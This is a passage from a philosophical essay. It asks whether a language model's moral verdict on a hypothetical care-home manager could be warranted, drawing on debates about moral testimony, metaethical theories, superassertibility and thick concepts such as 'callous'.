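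Hills gives two reasons why moral understanding matters. It helps people judge new cases correctly, and it lets them do the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills considers a third, who does so only because someone said it was right. She thinks this shopkeeper acts rightly, but that the action lacks moral worth because it wasn't chosen for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks acting on moral advice can be acting for the right reason, just as a patient can have a good reason to take a medicine because a good doctor advised it.

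Many philosophers think that understanding why something is true is just knowing why it is true. Hills replies that telling someone a fact doesn't usually give them the abilities she associates with understanding, whatever those abilities are called. Others think understanding takes more than knowledge. According to Simion, Sarah McGrath compares understanding to seeing that a conclusion follows from its premises, rather than merely knowing that it does.

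These accounts differ on what tests could show. If moral understanding consists of judgements and abilities, then good performance on many unfamiliar cases is strong evidence of it, whether the speaker is a person or a machine. If it also requires an inner act of grasping, even perfect performance might not settle whether the speaker has it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's success in moral scenarios doesn't show that it has the understanding or concern that normally ground a person's judgement. Hills could agree if the successes were few or resembled the training material, but less easily if the model kept choosing the right reasons in cases unlike any in that material.

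### Experts who speak at second hand

Jennifer Lackey argues that even outside ethics, knowing something isn't always enough to be entitled to assert it. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) examines one such case at length. Matilda is an oncologist, and her patient Derek's scan results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda then tells Derek that he has it. Lackey grants that Matilda knows this, since the diagnosis is correct and Nancy is reliable. But she thinks Matilda shouldn't assert it flatly, because an oncologist ought to be able to explain or justify a diagnosis at least in part.

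Lackey calls Matilda's knowledge "isolated second-hand knowledge" because it comes entirely from what someone else told her, and she knows almost nothing else relevant to the diagnosis. Lackey makes the same complaint about a NASA manager who neglects his duties and then tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The manager is right, but he knows this only because a colleague told him that morning.

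Bird and Hills reply that science and medicine couldn't function if experts avoided such assertions. They describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends her the results of routine blood tests without the underlying data, unless the data are hard to interpret. When she tells a patient that he is anaemic, she relies entirely on the laboratory, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, likewise gave the public many findings that other people had analysed.

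Lackey's rule also has a strange consequence for Matilda. She could tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and agree that whatever Nancy knows is true, but she couldn't tell him that he has cancer.

According to Bird and Hills, the NASA manager let the committee down because it had invited him to apply his expertise to exactly that question. If the committee had called a colleague of his out of the audience at the last minute, it might have been disappointed to get only second-hand information, but the colleague wouldn't have cheated it. What experts owe their hearers therefore depends on the relationship between them, not just on the speaker's expertise.

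Bird and Hills limit their conclusion to science and medicine. They leave open whether ethics is different, because it may be important for people to reach their own moral judgements. Dividing up the work also requires some way of telling whose work to trust. A hospital can check Nancy's diagnoses against what doctors later find, but Hills points out that ethics has no accredited or universally recognised experts. She adds that an adviser only needs to be right about the question at hand. Still, it can be hard to tell whether the adviser is right without answering the question first.

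### Whether moral claims need a norm of their own

Philosophers who see no special problem in relying on moral testimony are called optimists, and their opponents are called pessimists. According to Hills, the optimist Paulina Sliwa gives three explanations for why relying on it can look odd. Some examples involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that it's wrong to kill the innocent, and their ignorance is what disturbs us. Others involve controversial questions, such as whether to eat meat, and it is hard to identify a reliable adviser on a controversial question in any subject. In still others, the person asking seems to be avoiding responsibility. Sliwa thinks that without these features, nothing is wrong with relying on moral testimony.

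Karen Jones gives an example in which trusting moral testimony seems better than refusing to. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising subtle forms of it. When women tell him that certain men are sexist, he often can't see why. Jones argues that he should accept what they say, since he has good reason to think they judge sexism better than he does.

These arguments are about believing moral claims and Kelp's puzzle is about asserting them, but Sliwa's explanation can be extended to the pub case. Whether people should boycott a business is often controversial, so a verdict without reasons might sound presumptuous even from someone who had thought about it carefully. Repeating the news from the interrupted phone call sounds more natural: "He's done something terrible, but I don't know what yet." If that is a proper assertion, moral understanding isn't necessary for every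 moral assertion.

Lewis has examples that suggest a speaker does need moral understanding. It sounds very odd to say "It's wrong to give money to hate groups, but I don't know any reason why." Sliwa could answer that this sounds odd because the speaker is ignorant of something basic, and would do so however the speaker had learned that such giving is wrong. On balance, moral understanding looks more like something hearers can reasonably expect in many conversations than a requirement for every moral assertion. They can expect it more from someone who offers moral advice than from someone who passes on news.

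Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a position between the optimists and the pessimists. On this view, you shouldn't form a moral judgement just because someone else holds it, but another person's disagreement can be a reason to doubt a judgement you already hold. If you calculate your share of a restaurant bill as £17.88 and the nine other diners get £17.99, you should become less sure of your arithmetic. Likewise, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong might become less confident, or suspend judgement, when an equally competent person disagrees. Lee and colleagues argue that many objections to moral testimony don't apply here, because a person who only becomes less confident hasn't adopted a new moral judgement. But they suspect that moral disagreement may not always have the same force as disagreement about ordinary facts.

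The daughter of the neglected resident could use a model in this way. If she thought the manager had done nothing wrong and the model's verdict differed, she could recheck her reasons without adopting that verdict. But she would first need evidence that the model's verdicts on such cases are about as reliable as her own.

### Which conditions a model could meet

The norms that Kelp, Simion, Lewis and Lackey propose are for human speakers. Applying them to language models is an extrapolation, and it assumes that models can assert things, which is in doubt.

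A model can easily meet Simion's requirement to explain. It can tell the daughter that the letter hid a danger from people who were entitled to know about it, and add detail if she asks. The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. The model would need something that counts as belief, and its verdict would have to be correct by more than luck. Its record on settled cases could help to show that it wasn't just lucky.

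Lewis's norm depends on what the verdict is based on. Testers could probe this by changing the facts and the daughter's tone separately. They could also test each of Hills's six abilities with cases that differ enough from the training material. Good results would support the claim that the model understands, unless understanding also requires an inner grasp that no test of answers can detect.

Lee and colleagues describe a form of pessimism according to which moral judgements require emotional responses, or are inappropriate without them. A model without feelings would not meet that condition, however good its answers were. On Kelp's account, a model without understanding would break the norm for speakers, but like the barista it could still produce something good. The daughter might read its explanation, see for herself that it was right, and come to understand why the letter was wrong.

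Lackey's objection applies less directly than it first appears to. A model's moral views come from other people, but its verdict on this manager does not repeat anyone's report, and it is not isolated as Matilda's diagnosis was, because the model has processed a vast number of arguments about honesty and care. The model would be more like Matilda if graders had rewarded it for condemning a certain practice and nothing else it had learned supported that verdict. If a company advertised such a model as a careful moral adviser, Bird and Hills's point about relationships would also apply, because users would expect it to have worked out its answers.

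Lewis argues that when someone makes a moral claim without qualification, hearers may assume the speaker judged the matter personally, because everyone knows that people usually form moral beliefs this way. Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models, so a user who makes the same assumption about a model may be misled when it says only "It was wrong." The model could reduce this risk by saying "Many people would call this wrong, because the families couldn't protect their relatives from a danger they didn't know about." This claim is weaker, and surveys could test the part about what people think.

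As Lewis's earlier paper suggests, a model could also ask questions, such as what the families would have done if they had known about the cut. *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, makes a related proposal for artificial moral advisers. It argues that inspiring people to act morally improves their motivation, whereas merely telling them what to do does not. If the daughter reached the verdict by answering the model's questions, the judgement would be hers, and she could give her own reasons for it. But the questions could still steer her. A model that asked only about the families, and never whether the manager had fought the cut, would lead her towards condemnation without asserting anything.

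## What counts as a warrant under rival theories of morality

Suppose the daughter has confirmed that the manager chose to halve the night staff, could have afforded not to, and knew that the letter to the families was untrue. These facts alone would not warrant the claim "It was wrong," whether the daughter or the model made it. What else is needed depends on what moral claims are, which is the subject of metaethics.

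Cognitivists hold that moral claims state beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express something else, such as disapproval. Realists are cognitivists who think that some moral claims are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them.

### Moral facts that people discover

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes moral naturalists as realists who believe that moral facts are natural facts. The Cornell realists, a well-known group of naturalists, compare moral facts to psychological ones, which ultimately consist of physical facts. On this view, the wrongness of the manager's conduct might consist in the danger to helpless people and the deception that stopped their families from protecting them. A speaker would need evidence of these features and a reason to think that they make conduct wrong.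 To find that reason, some Cornell realists rely on "wide reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles, their verdicts on cases and their beliefs about the world until they all fit together.

On a naturalist view, a warrant doesn't require feelings, so a system that reliably recognised the morally relevant features could have one. Dogkas rules this out in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, arguing that realist moral judgement requires a causal connection with moral facts, whereas a language model has only statistical relations between words. But when people write that someone deceived them or left them in pain, what happened to them helps to cause what they write, and a model learns from that writing. A historian who has only documents is connected with the past in much the same way. The connection could still fail, for example if graders rewarded comforting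 verdicts over correct ones, which gives naturalists a reason to examine a model's record but not to dismiss the model in advance.

A passage quoted in the online collection *moral naturalism* also challenges the comparison with science. It considers a brain in a vat, whose experiences are mostly false. Such a brain could learn very little science, but the passage denies that it would have as much trouble acquiring moral wisdom. If that is right, a model's lack of direct perception matters more for finding out what happened on the ward than for grasping moral principles.

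The *Online guide to the moral realism debate* explains that traditional non-naturalists believe moral properties lie beyond the natural world and that people know about them through rational intuition. Critics call this view "spooky". Rational intuition is supposed to be an intellectual insight, like seeing that a part can't be bigger than the whole, not a gut feeling. W. D. Ross thought people can see in this way that breaking a promise counts against an act, but can have only a considered opinion about whether a particular act is wrong overall. An intuitionist could therefore be surer that deceiving the families counted against the manager's conduct than that the conduct was wrong overall.

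A system incapable of insight could get this warrant only from people who have the insight. But Robert Audi holds that adequately understanding a basic moral principle is enough to justify believing it. If he is right, a model might need only the abilities that Hills associates with moral understanding.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, argues that realists take on two further burdens. The first falls on realists who think moral judgements represent facts as photographs represent a scene. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, something must be wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. These realists must likewise show that every moral disagreement not due to vagueness involves a defect in somebody's thinking. Wright doubts that every dispute over mercy killing or the moral status of animals involves such a defect.

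Second, moral facts should have effects that don't depend on anyone noticing them. Ice on a pond makes people believe the pond is frozen, but it also sends goldfish to the bottom, makes people slip and brings a thermometer down to zero. Wright finds it hard to think of anything similar that happens because somebody had an obligation. He accepts that this isn't a problem for naturalists. If the wrongness of the staffing cut consists partly in the danger to residents, for example, it helps to explain why they came to harm. For other realists, the lack of such effects means nobody can check a moral judge, human or artificial, as they would check a thermometer.

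### Moral facts that people make

Constructivists think that moral truths result from a procedure of reasoning or agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The families could reasonably reject a principle that let managers conceal staffing cuts, because they would lose the chance to complain or move their relatives. The manager's wish to avoid alarming them is a weaker reason for allowing concealment. A system could work through these reasons without feeling anything, provided it gave them the right weight.

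Christine Korsgaard's constructivism is harder for a machine to satisfy. She derives obligations from the position of someone who must decide what to do and asks whether they can endorse their own reasons. A system that never faces such decisions could work out what people are committed to, but it would be describing their obligations from outside.

Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a culture, a group or a person. On this view, "It was wrong" would be warranted if the speaker had good evidence that the manager broke the relevant standards, and a system without feelings could have that evidence. The difficulty is deciding whose standards are relevant. The daughter, the manager and the graders who trained the model may have different standards, and the model's "It was wrong" doesn't specify which apply.

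In John MacFarlane's form of relativism, a claim's truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it, so the same answer could be true as the daughter assesses it and false as the manager does. Wright (2016) points out in *Assessment-Sensitivity* that MacFarlane, unlike the ancient relativist Protagoras, doesn't make a claim about all truth. If moral talk is relative in MacFarlane's sense, a warrant for the daughter might not be a warrant for anyone else.

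### Claims that express attitudes

A. J. Ayer thought that calling an act wrong adds no factual content to a description of it and only expresses disapproval. Later expressivists tried to explain why people still talk about moral truth. According to Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism", saying "It's true that the act was wrong" just repeats the disapproval. Saying that the act would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it expresses disapproval of such acts whatever people think of them. People who admit they might be mistaken are allowing that they might give up the attitude if they were better informed or more sensitive.

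Allan Gibbard thinks that calling the manager's conduct wrong expresses acceptance of norms under which it makes sense for the manager to feel guilty and for others to be angry. Like Blackburn, he thinks people who express such states can also call moral claims true or false.

Expressivists also have to explain moral logic. Wright gives this example:

1. Stealing is wrong.
2. If stealing is wrong, conniving at stealing is wrong.
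3. So conniving at stealing is wrong.

Suppose someone accepts that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then conniving at it is wrong, but denies that conniving is wrong. That person is irrational. But on an early proposal of Blackburn's, the conditional claim expresses only approval of combining disapproval of stealing with disapproval of conniving. Someone who accepted both premises without disapproving of conniving would then fail to live up to their own values, but would not be irrational. Blackburn later changed his account, but Wright (1989), in *Misunderstandings Made Manifest*, agrees with Bob Hale that the new version implicitly abandons expressivism.

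Gibbard's solution is to treat a moral judgement as ruling out combinations of a way the world could be and a complete set of norms. Accepting both premises rules out every combination in which conniving is acceptable, so a person who accepts them and rejects the conclusion has ruled out every combination. Critics reply that this shows which judgements conflict, but doesn't explain why attitudes should conflict the way beliefs do.

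An expressivist can still distinguish better and worse grounds for saying "It was wrong." The speaker should have the facts right, judge similar cases alike and expect the attitude the claim expresses to survive further reflection. But the speaker must also have that attitude. If disapproval has to be felt, a system without feelings can't sincerely express it. Accepting a norm in Gibbard's sense depends more on what one is prepared to do and to say in discussion than on what one feels. A model that condemned both the manager's letter and a similar one from a nursery, and never misled its own users about risks, might come close to accepting a norm against such deception.

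Dogkas calls language models "mechanical expressivists". On this account, a model has no attitudes of its own, and its moral language expresses a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text. Dogkas warns that this averaging discards minority views as noise, and that people who reason with the model drift towards the majority view.

The name is misleading, because Blackburn and Gibbard explain a moral claim by the speaker's own state of mind. A system that passes on other people's attitudes is more like an opinion survey than a disapproving speaker. Post-training also moves a finished model's answers towards what graders prefer, so its output isn't simply an average. Dogkas discusses post-training too, but as a further push towards the majority, and the paper tests none of these claims on a model. If the account were correct, "It was wrong" would be evidence of what many people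 would say about the manager, but the daughter would still need a reason to think they were right.

### If no moral claim is true

Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, though Dines notes in *Ethics Without Errors* that on some versions of the theory they are neither true nor false. J. L. Mackie argued that calling an act wrong implies a reason not to do it that applies whatever anyone wants, and that no such reasons exist. "It was wrong" would then be untrue even if the manager had done everything the daughter suspects, so the truth and knowledge norms would forbid her to assert it. The justification norm might still allow it if she had good reasons for her moral beliefs and had never seen a convincing case for error theory.

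Fictionalists such as Richard Joyce recommend keeping moral talk as a useful fiction. On this view, "It was wrong" is warranted if it fits the fiction and serves the fiction's purposes, such as helping people cooperate. A system without feelings could make claims that meet this standard, but neither it nor a person would be asserting them as literally true.

Wright asks why, if people can tell acceptable moral claims from unacceptable ones, they shouldn't call the acceptable ones true. In *Realism Pure and Simple* (1994), he argues that error theorists have to show either that accepted opinions hardly ever meet the standards people actually use, or that the relevant notion of truth requires more than lasting success by those standards. Mackie would presumably defend the second, since he thought ordinary speakers claim an absolute authority for morality.

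| Theory | What licenses "It was wrong" | Could a system without feelings or intuitions have this licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Evidence of the natural features that make conduct wrong | Yes, if it recognises them reliably |
| Non-naturalist realism | Insight into moral principles and good judgement in applying them | At second hand, unless understanding the principles is enough |
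| Constructivism | Reasoning that shows the conduct breaks principles people must accept | Yes for Scanlon, doubtful for Korsgaard |
| Relativism | Evidence that the conduct breaks the relevant standards | Yes, once it is clear whose standards count |
| Expressivism | An informed, consistent attitude against the conduct | Not if attitudes need feelings, perhaps if accepting norms is enough |
| Error theory with fictionalism | Fit with a useful fiction, but no literal truth | Yes, to the same extent as a person |

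### Warrant that lasts

Wright wants to allow that moral claims can be true without adopting realism, but he can't equate truth with present warrant. In *Response to Commentators* (1996), he explains that "not P" is true exactly when P isn't true, but lacking a warrant for P doesn't mean having one for "not P". Before anyone has read the manager's letter, nobody has a warrant for calling it dishonest or for denying that it is. If truth were just present warrant, neither claim would be true.

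His alternative is superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if it is warranted in some state of information and stays warranted however much that information grows or improves. A definition of Wright's, quoted in Hoffmann's *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, requires that some warrant for the claim "would survive arbitrarily close scrutiny of its pedigree". If the manager's letter turned out to be forged, "dishonest" would have been warranted at first but never superassertible. Unlike Peirce's idea of truth as what is justified at the end of inquiry, superassertibility doesn't require inquiry to end.

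Wright thinks that truth amounts to different things in different subjects, just as identity depends on continuity in space and time for material objects but on something else for numbers. Superassertibility can serve as truth wherever it makes no sense to suppose that humans could never recognise a truth. Comedy seems to be such a subject, since a joke can hardly be funny in a way that no human could ever appreciate. Many people would also find it strange to say that an act was wrong for reasons that no careful and receptive person could ever recognise. For Wright, a moral truth is therefore a claim that people can justify by moral standards and that stays justified however much more thought they give it.

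Hoffmann objects that some claims could be true without ever being superassertible, such as claims about the matter inside a black hole, from which no information escapes. He also thinks a claim could conceivably be warranted even in ideal conditions and still be false. The black hole example is a problem for anyone who equates all truth with superassertibility, but not directly for Wright's view of ethics.

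A related problem does arise in the care-home case if the records burned and the manager died, because we might never be able to establish whether the manager knew the letter was untrue. Wright says that if truth depends on evidence, showing that a claim can never be warranted is itself a warrant for denying it. But it would be absurd to conclude that the manager didn't know just because the records burned. Superassertibility therefore suits the step from the facts to the judgment "wrong" better than it suits the facts themselves.

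The most serious worry is that a community's errors could also survive scrutiny. In a society where everyone believed that frail old people and their families have no right to know about risks in care, more information about the letter wouldn't change anyone's mind, because people would judge all of it by the same standards. "The manager did nothing wrong" might be superassertible for them.

Wright can reply that further scrutiny includes scrutiny of the standards. Members of this society might notice that they condemn hiding risks from hospital patients and be unable to explain the difference. But he concedes that people can judge whether their standards have improved only by using their own moral sensibilities, and that moral standards may be irreducibly local. He adds that realism would be little comfort in that case, because some cultures, possibly including ours, would inevitably miss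 the moral facts. He is right, but a realist can at least say that such a society is mistaken. Jeremy Randel Koons suggests that moral correctness plausibly lies between what a community happens to think and something completely separate from its practice.

The same worry applies to testing a model's moral verdict by giving the model more facts and objections. The verdict wasn't superassertible if the model has to give it up, but keeping it is weaker evidence that it is superassertible when the objections come from people or models with the same moral outlook.

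### Building a theory into a moral adviser

In *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) argue that engineers who build a moral adviser inevitably build metaethical assumptions into it. An adviser designed on naturalist realist assumptions would be like a "moral microscope", able to reveal moral facts that people had missed. But if it contradicted ordinary moral norms, users would have no agreed method for telling whether it had discovered a moral fact or made a mistake.

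An AI adviser might also present human biases as moral facts. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the first option was described as 400 certain deaths, most preferred the gamble, although the outcomes and their probabilities were the same. An adviser that learned from such choices could treat an effect of wording as a moral difference.

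Klincewicz and Frank compare an anti-realist adviser to an automated food critic, whose opinions may be sophisticated but are still matters of taste. Users would have little reason to prefer its opinions to their own. Its builders would also have to give it some basic values, probably their own or those of their time and place, so it might only confirm what people already believed. They conclude that an anti-realist adviser poses fewer serious risks because it doesn't claim to have found moral facts, but that there is also much less reason to build one.

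The food critic is safer only if users know it is a critic. If both kinds of adviser say only "It was wrong," the daughter can't tell which one she is using, and she could accuse an innocent manager on the word of either.

In an earlier paper, Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, looked for the metaethical position that would be easiest to implement. They settled on three views:

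- **Anti-realism**, so that engineers don't have to build a detector of moral facts.
- **Cognitivism**, so that moral judgements have contents like those of sentences and don't require emotions.
- **Externalism**, the view that someone can judge an act wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it.

Internalists hold that a person who isn't motivated by a moral judgement hasn't genuinely made one. Externalists think a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, as some psychopaths seem to do when they tell right from wrong without caring about it. An internalist would expect a machine that makes moral judgements to be motivated by them, but it is unclear what motivation would be for a machine.

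Frank and Klincewicz say that fictionalism may come closest to this combination. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, presents it as the least demanding stance for a user who wants to accept a machine's advice as moral judgement. Their questions differ slightly, but the answer applies to both because a machine can more easily meet a user's conditions for moral judgement when there are fewer of them. But advice can count as moral judgement without being warranted. A daughter who adopted fictionalism for this purpose could accept "It was wrong" as a moral judgement, but she would have to accept that it wasn't literally true.

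### Moral judgement without a human mind

Lu argues that cognitivism and non-cognitivism would both need revising for some future AI systems. Lu imagines systems that work out moral principles, form intentions based on them, and revise them after reflection. Cognitivists explain moral judgements as expressions of belief, and non-cognitivists explain them as expressions of states such as emotions or desires. Neither explanation would fit these systems if they had no emotions, desires, or beliefs in the human sense, which Lu thinks is possible.

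One way to avoid this problem is to define moral judgements by the type of sentence used. Cognitivists would then treat "Genocide is wrong" as an assertion, while non-cognitivists would treat it as something like a command. Lu replies that both sides rely on mental states to explain why a sentence is an assertion or something like a command.

Wright (2001), by contrast, argues in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* that whether a sentence can be true or false depends on surface features of language. "It was wrong" qualifies because people can deny it, put it after "if", and hold it to recognised standards of warrant. The sentence could then be true whatever produced it. Frank Jackson and others have objected that sincere assertions also express beliefs, which makes mental states relevant again. That objection bears more on whether a machine asserts or judges anything than on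 whether the sentence it produces has good grounds.

A cognitivist could also define beliefs by what they do, such as guiding inference and changing in response to evidence. Lu defines moral reasoning and reflection by their functions too, and there seems to be no reason to treat belief differently. Lu's argument therefore works best against versions of cognitivism that require a human kind of belief. Non-cognitivists who require felt emotion have a harder problem.

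Lu denies that current language models reason morally, partly because they produce moral sentences by predicting tokens. But Lu credits the program AlphaGo with insight into Go, even though it chooses moves by calculating their effect on its chances of winning. If calculation doesn't rule out insight into Go, prediction alone shouldn't rule out moral reasoning. A more informative test would be whether a model can work out a principle that nobody gave it, and revise the principle when it leads to a bad result.

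### Warrant while the theories remain in dispute

People rarely settle metaethics before they call something wrong, and it would be odd to forbid them to do so until they had. One way to proceed is to look for grounds that supporters of several theories would accept. For the verdict on the manager, these might be:

1. The speaker has the facts right, including what the manager knew and could have done instead.
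2. The speaker can identify what counts against the conduct and weigh it against what counts in its favour.
3. The verdict fits the speaker's verdicts on similar cases.
4. The verdict survives the best objections, including the manager's.

Naturalists could treat these grounds as evidence of a moral fact, and non-naturalists could use them to check their intuitions. Many constructivists would count them as part of the reasoning that makes the verdict correct. Expressivists could ask for them before trusting their own disapproval, while relativists would add only that how the grounds are weighed depends on somebody's standards. A system without feelings could in principle supply all four grounds.

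Error theorists would still deny that the verdict was true. If the daughter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they are right, she can't consistently be more than 80 per cent confident that the manager did wrong. She could instead claim only that if anything is wrong, what the manager did was, which an error theorist needn't dispute. But the doubt raised by error theory applies equally to every moral claim that people make, so it isn't a reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person.

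Some conditions for warrant concern the speaker rather than the verdict. If an expressivist is right that moral judgement requires felt disapproval, a model can't make the judgement, however good its grounds. The daughter can still use those grounds to reach her own judgement.

This approach helps less in hard cases. Suppose the home would have had to close without the cut. Two careful people could meet all four conditions and still disagree about whether the cut was wrong. A realist would say that at least one was mistaken, while a relativist might say that each was right by their own standards. Supporters of different theories could still agree on the narrower claim that hiding the cut from the families counted against the manager. A model would have better grounds for making this claim than for saying "It was wrong."

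## Claims that describe and evaluate at once

In its verdict on the care-home manager, the model used the words "callous" and "dishonest" before it said "wrong". The first two are thick words, which apply only to certain kinds of act. A dishonest act has to involve misleading someone or trying to, and a callous act has to involve indifference to somebody's suffering. If the manager halved the night staff after misreading a spreadsheet, the cut wasn't callous, though it may still have been wrong.

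Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he seems to have taken the word "thick" from Gilbert Ryle, who called a description thick if it included people's intentions and purposes as well as their movements. Williams held that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether the manager was callous depends on the facts, and a callous manager gives families a reason to act, for example by moving their relatives. Philosophers disagree about how one word can both describe and guide action, and the answer affects what grounds a speaker needs for using it.

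### What "callous" adds to the facts

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn think the description and the evaluation in a thick word can be separated. On the simplest version of this view, "The manager was callous" means that the manager was indifferent to the residents' suffering and that the manager's conduct was bad. A speaker would need evidence of the indifference and a reason to condemn the conduct. Blackburn thinks people must be able to separate the two parts to criticise a word. Some men, for example, call grown women "cute" because they admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance. Anyone who objects has to pick out that appearance and ask whether it deserves admiration.

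The simplest version would count too many acts as callous. A paramedic who ignores a patient's screams in order to set a broken leg, and then overcharges for the visit, has disregarded suffering and done something bad, but hasn't been callous. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka avoid this problem by connecting the description to the evaluation. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because it involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The word "greater" puts a second evaluation inside the description, so nobody can apply "courageous" without judging which goals are worth the risk.

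"Callous" could work similarly. The manager's conduct would be callous if the manager gave the residents' suffering less weight than it deserved and the conduct was bad for that reason. Someone who called it callous would then need a defensible view of how much weight the suffering deserved, as well as evidence of how much the manager gave it. Two people could agree about everything the manager knew and felt and still disagree about whether the conduct was callous.

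Philosophers usually read Williams, John McDowell and Hilary Putnam as holding that a thick concept is a single unit. They can agree that callousness always involves some kind of indifference, but they deny that any neutral description plus "bad" is equivalent to it. A speaker who has learned to recognise callousness would support the claim by pointing out details and comparing them with clear cases. If the manager read the call-bell log and went straight back to planning the summer fête, for instance, anyone who understands the word should see that it fits. The speaker wouldn't have to show separately that the indifference was bad. People often do argue about character this way, but arguing this way makes mistakes hard to correct, because someone who learned the word from poor examples would use it just as confidently.

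Pekka Väyrynen holds that the meaning of "callous" is purely descriptive. Speakers convey disapproval by using it because everyone knows that people who use the word generally disapprove of what it describes. This disapproval is normally "not at issue", meaning that speakers take it for granted while making a point about the manager. Evidence of the manager's indifference would warrant the literal claim. The speaker should also be able to defend the disapproval, but the claim could still be true if the disapproval were misplaced, whereas on Elstein and Hurka's analysis it would be false.

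All three analyses require evidence of what the manager cared about. Emails, meeting minutes and the manager's response to earlier complaints could provide it. For "dishonest", the evidence only has to show that the manager knew the letter was untrue.

### Whether speakers can take the evaluation back

Speakers can usually take back something they only hinted at. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left, but can add "In fact, I ate them all" without contradiction. Philosophers call such a hint a conversational implicature. If the evaluation in a thick word were a conversational implicature, people could call an act rude and add, without contradiction, that they weren't criticising it.

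Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested whether people accept this. They recruited 868 native English speakers online and excluded 89 who failed a short training in what "contradict" means. The remaining 779 each read one type of sentence, in which a speaker conveyed something and then took it back with "but by that I am not saying". Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). Six of the thick words were negative (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish and vicious) and six were positive (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest and virtuous).

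| What the speaker took back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning | It's a couch, but not furniture | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour | What Amy did was rude, but not in any negative sense | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character | Amy is rude, but that's nothing negative | 7.21 |
| Praise of character | Amy is friendly, but that's nothing positive | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour | What Amy did was friendly, but not in any positive sense | 5.98 |
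| A hint that the wording usually carries | Zoe ate some of the cookies, and maybe all | 3.04 |
| A hint that depends on the situation | The chocolate is good value, but we needn't buy it | 2.70 |

Participants found it about as contradictory to call someone rude without criticising them as to call something a couch without calling it furniture. Willemsen and Reuter concluded that the results favour treating the evaluation as part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that inference, because Väyrynen, who places the evaluation outside the literal claim, also expects a direct denial of it to sound wrong. His evidence comes from less direct ways of setting the evaluation aside, such as saying that a woman is chaste, whether or not that's a good thing. Willemsen and Reuter didn't test sentences like this, and they accept that their results don't refute every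 view that places the evaluation outside the literal claim. The experiment is still strong evidence against treating the evaluation as an ordinary hint.

Philosophers had not expected the gap between criticism and praise. For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" 5.12. One explanation is that people can easily think of someone being too honest, but not of someone being too cruel in a way that makes the cruelty good. If so, the gap should be smaller for character than for single acts, since an honest character is nearly always a good thing, but Willemsen and Reuter found no significant difference in its size. Another explanation is that insults do damage, so hearers are less willing to let a speaker withdraw one. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, propose that positive words also have a weakened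 use in which the speaker stays more or less neutral. The gap may not be general, since *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), a study of English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words.

Willemsen and Reuter didn't test "callous". If it works like "cruel", though, the daughter will hear a condemnation in it whatever the model adds afterwards, so the model needs grounds for the condemnation as well as for the claim of indifference.

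### Extending a word to new cases

McDowell's case against separating description from evaluation, which he published in 1981, concerns situations that speakers have never discussed. Applied to "callous", the disentangling argument runs as follows:

1. If a neutral description fitted all callous acts and nothing else, someone could learn to pick out callous acts from that description alone, without understanding why anyone objects to them.
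2. Nobody could do this.
3. So "callous" doesn't consist of such a description with a negative evaluation added.

An outsider may have only a list of callous acts, such as joking at a funeral, evicting a tenant who has just had a stroke and leaving a call bell unanswered. These acts have little in common physically, so the list is little help in deciding whether a doctor is callous if she delivers bad news in two sentences because the patient asked for it straight. Insiders can see that she isn't, because they know what the word "callous" is for.

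Such words are hard to define neutrally. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses a model to score how impolite an answer is, and the model's instructions explain "impolite" using "disrespectful", "condescending" and "inconsiderate", which are also thick words.

Elstein and Hurka can accept that the outsider would fail. Their analysis gives only part of the description in neutral terms and leaves the rest to a judgement about what makes acts good or bad, so an outsider who couldn't make that judgement would misapply "callous". The description and the evaluation would still be separate parts. If they are right, the argument defeats only the view that a neutral description alone determines which acts are callous.

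Others think the outsider might succeed. People used the word "water" correctly long before anyone discovered that water is H2O. Callous acts might similarly share some complicated neutral property that nobody has yet identified, and an outsider might learn to recognize it from examples. McDowell's defenders reply that the acts are "shapeless", meaning that nothing unites them except their evaluative similarity. Väyrynen attributes the lack of neutral definitions to context. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude varies from one setting to another, so no fixed phrase will match the word, whether or not evaluation has anything to do with it.

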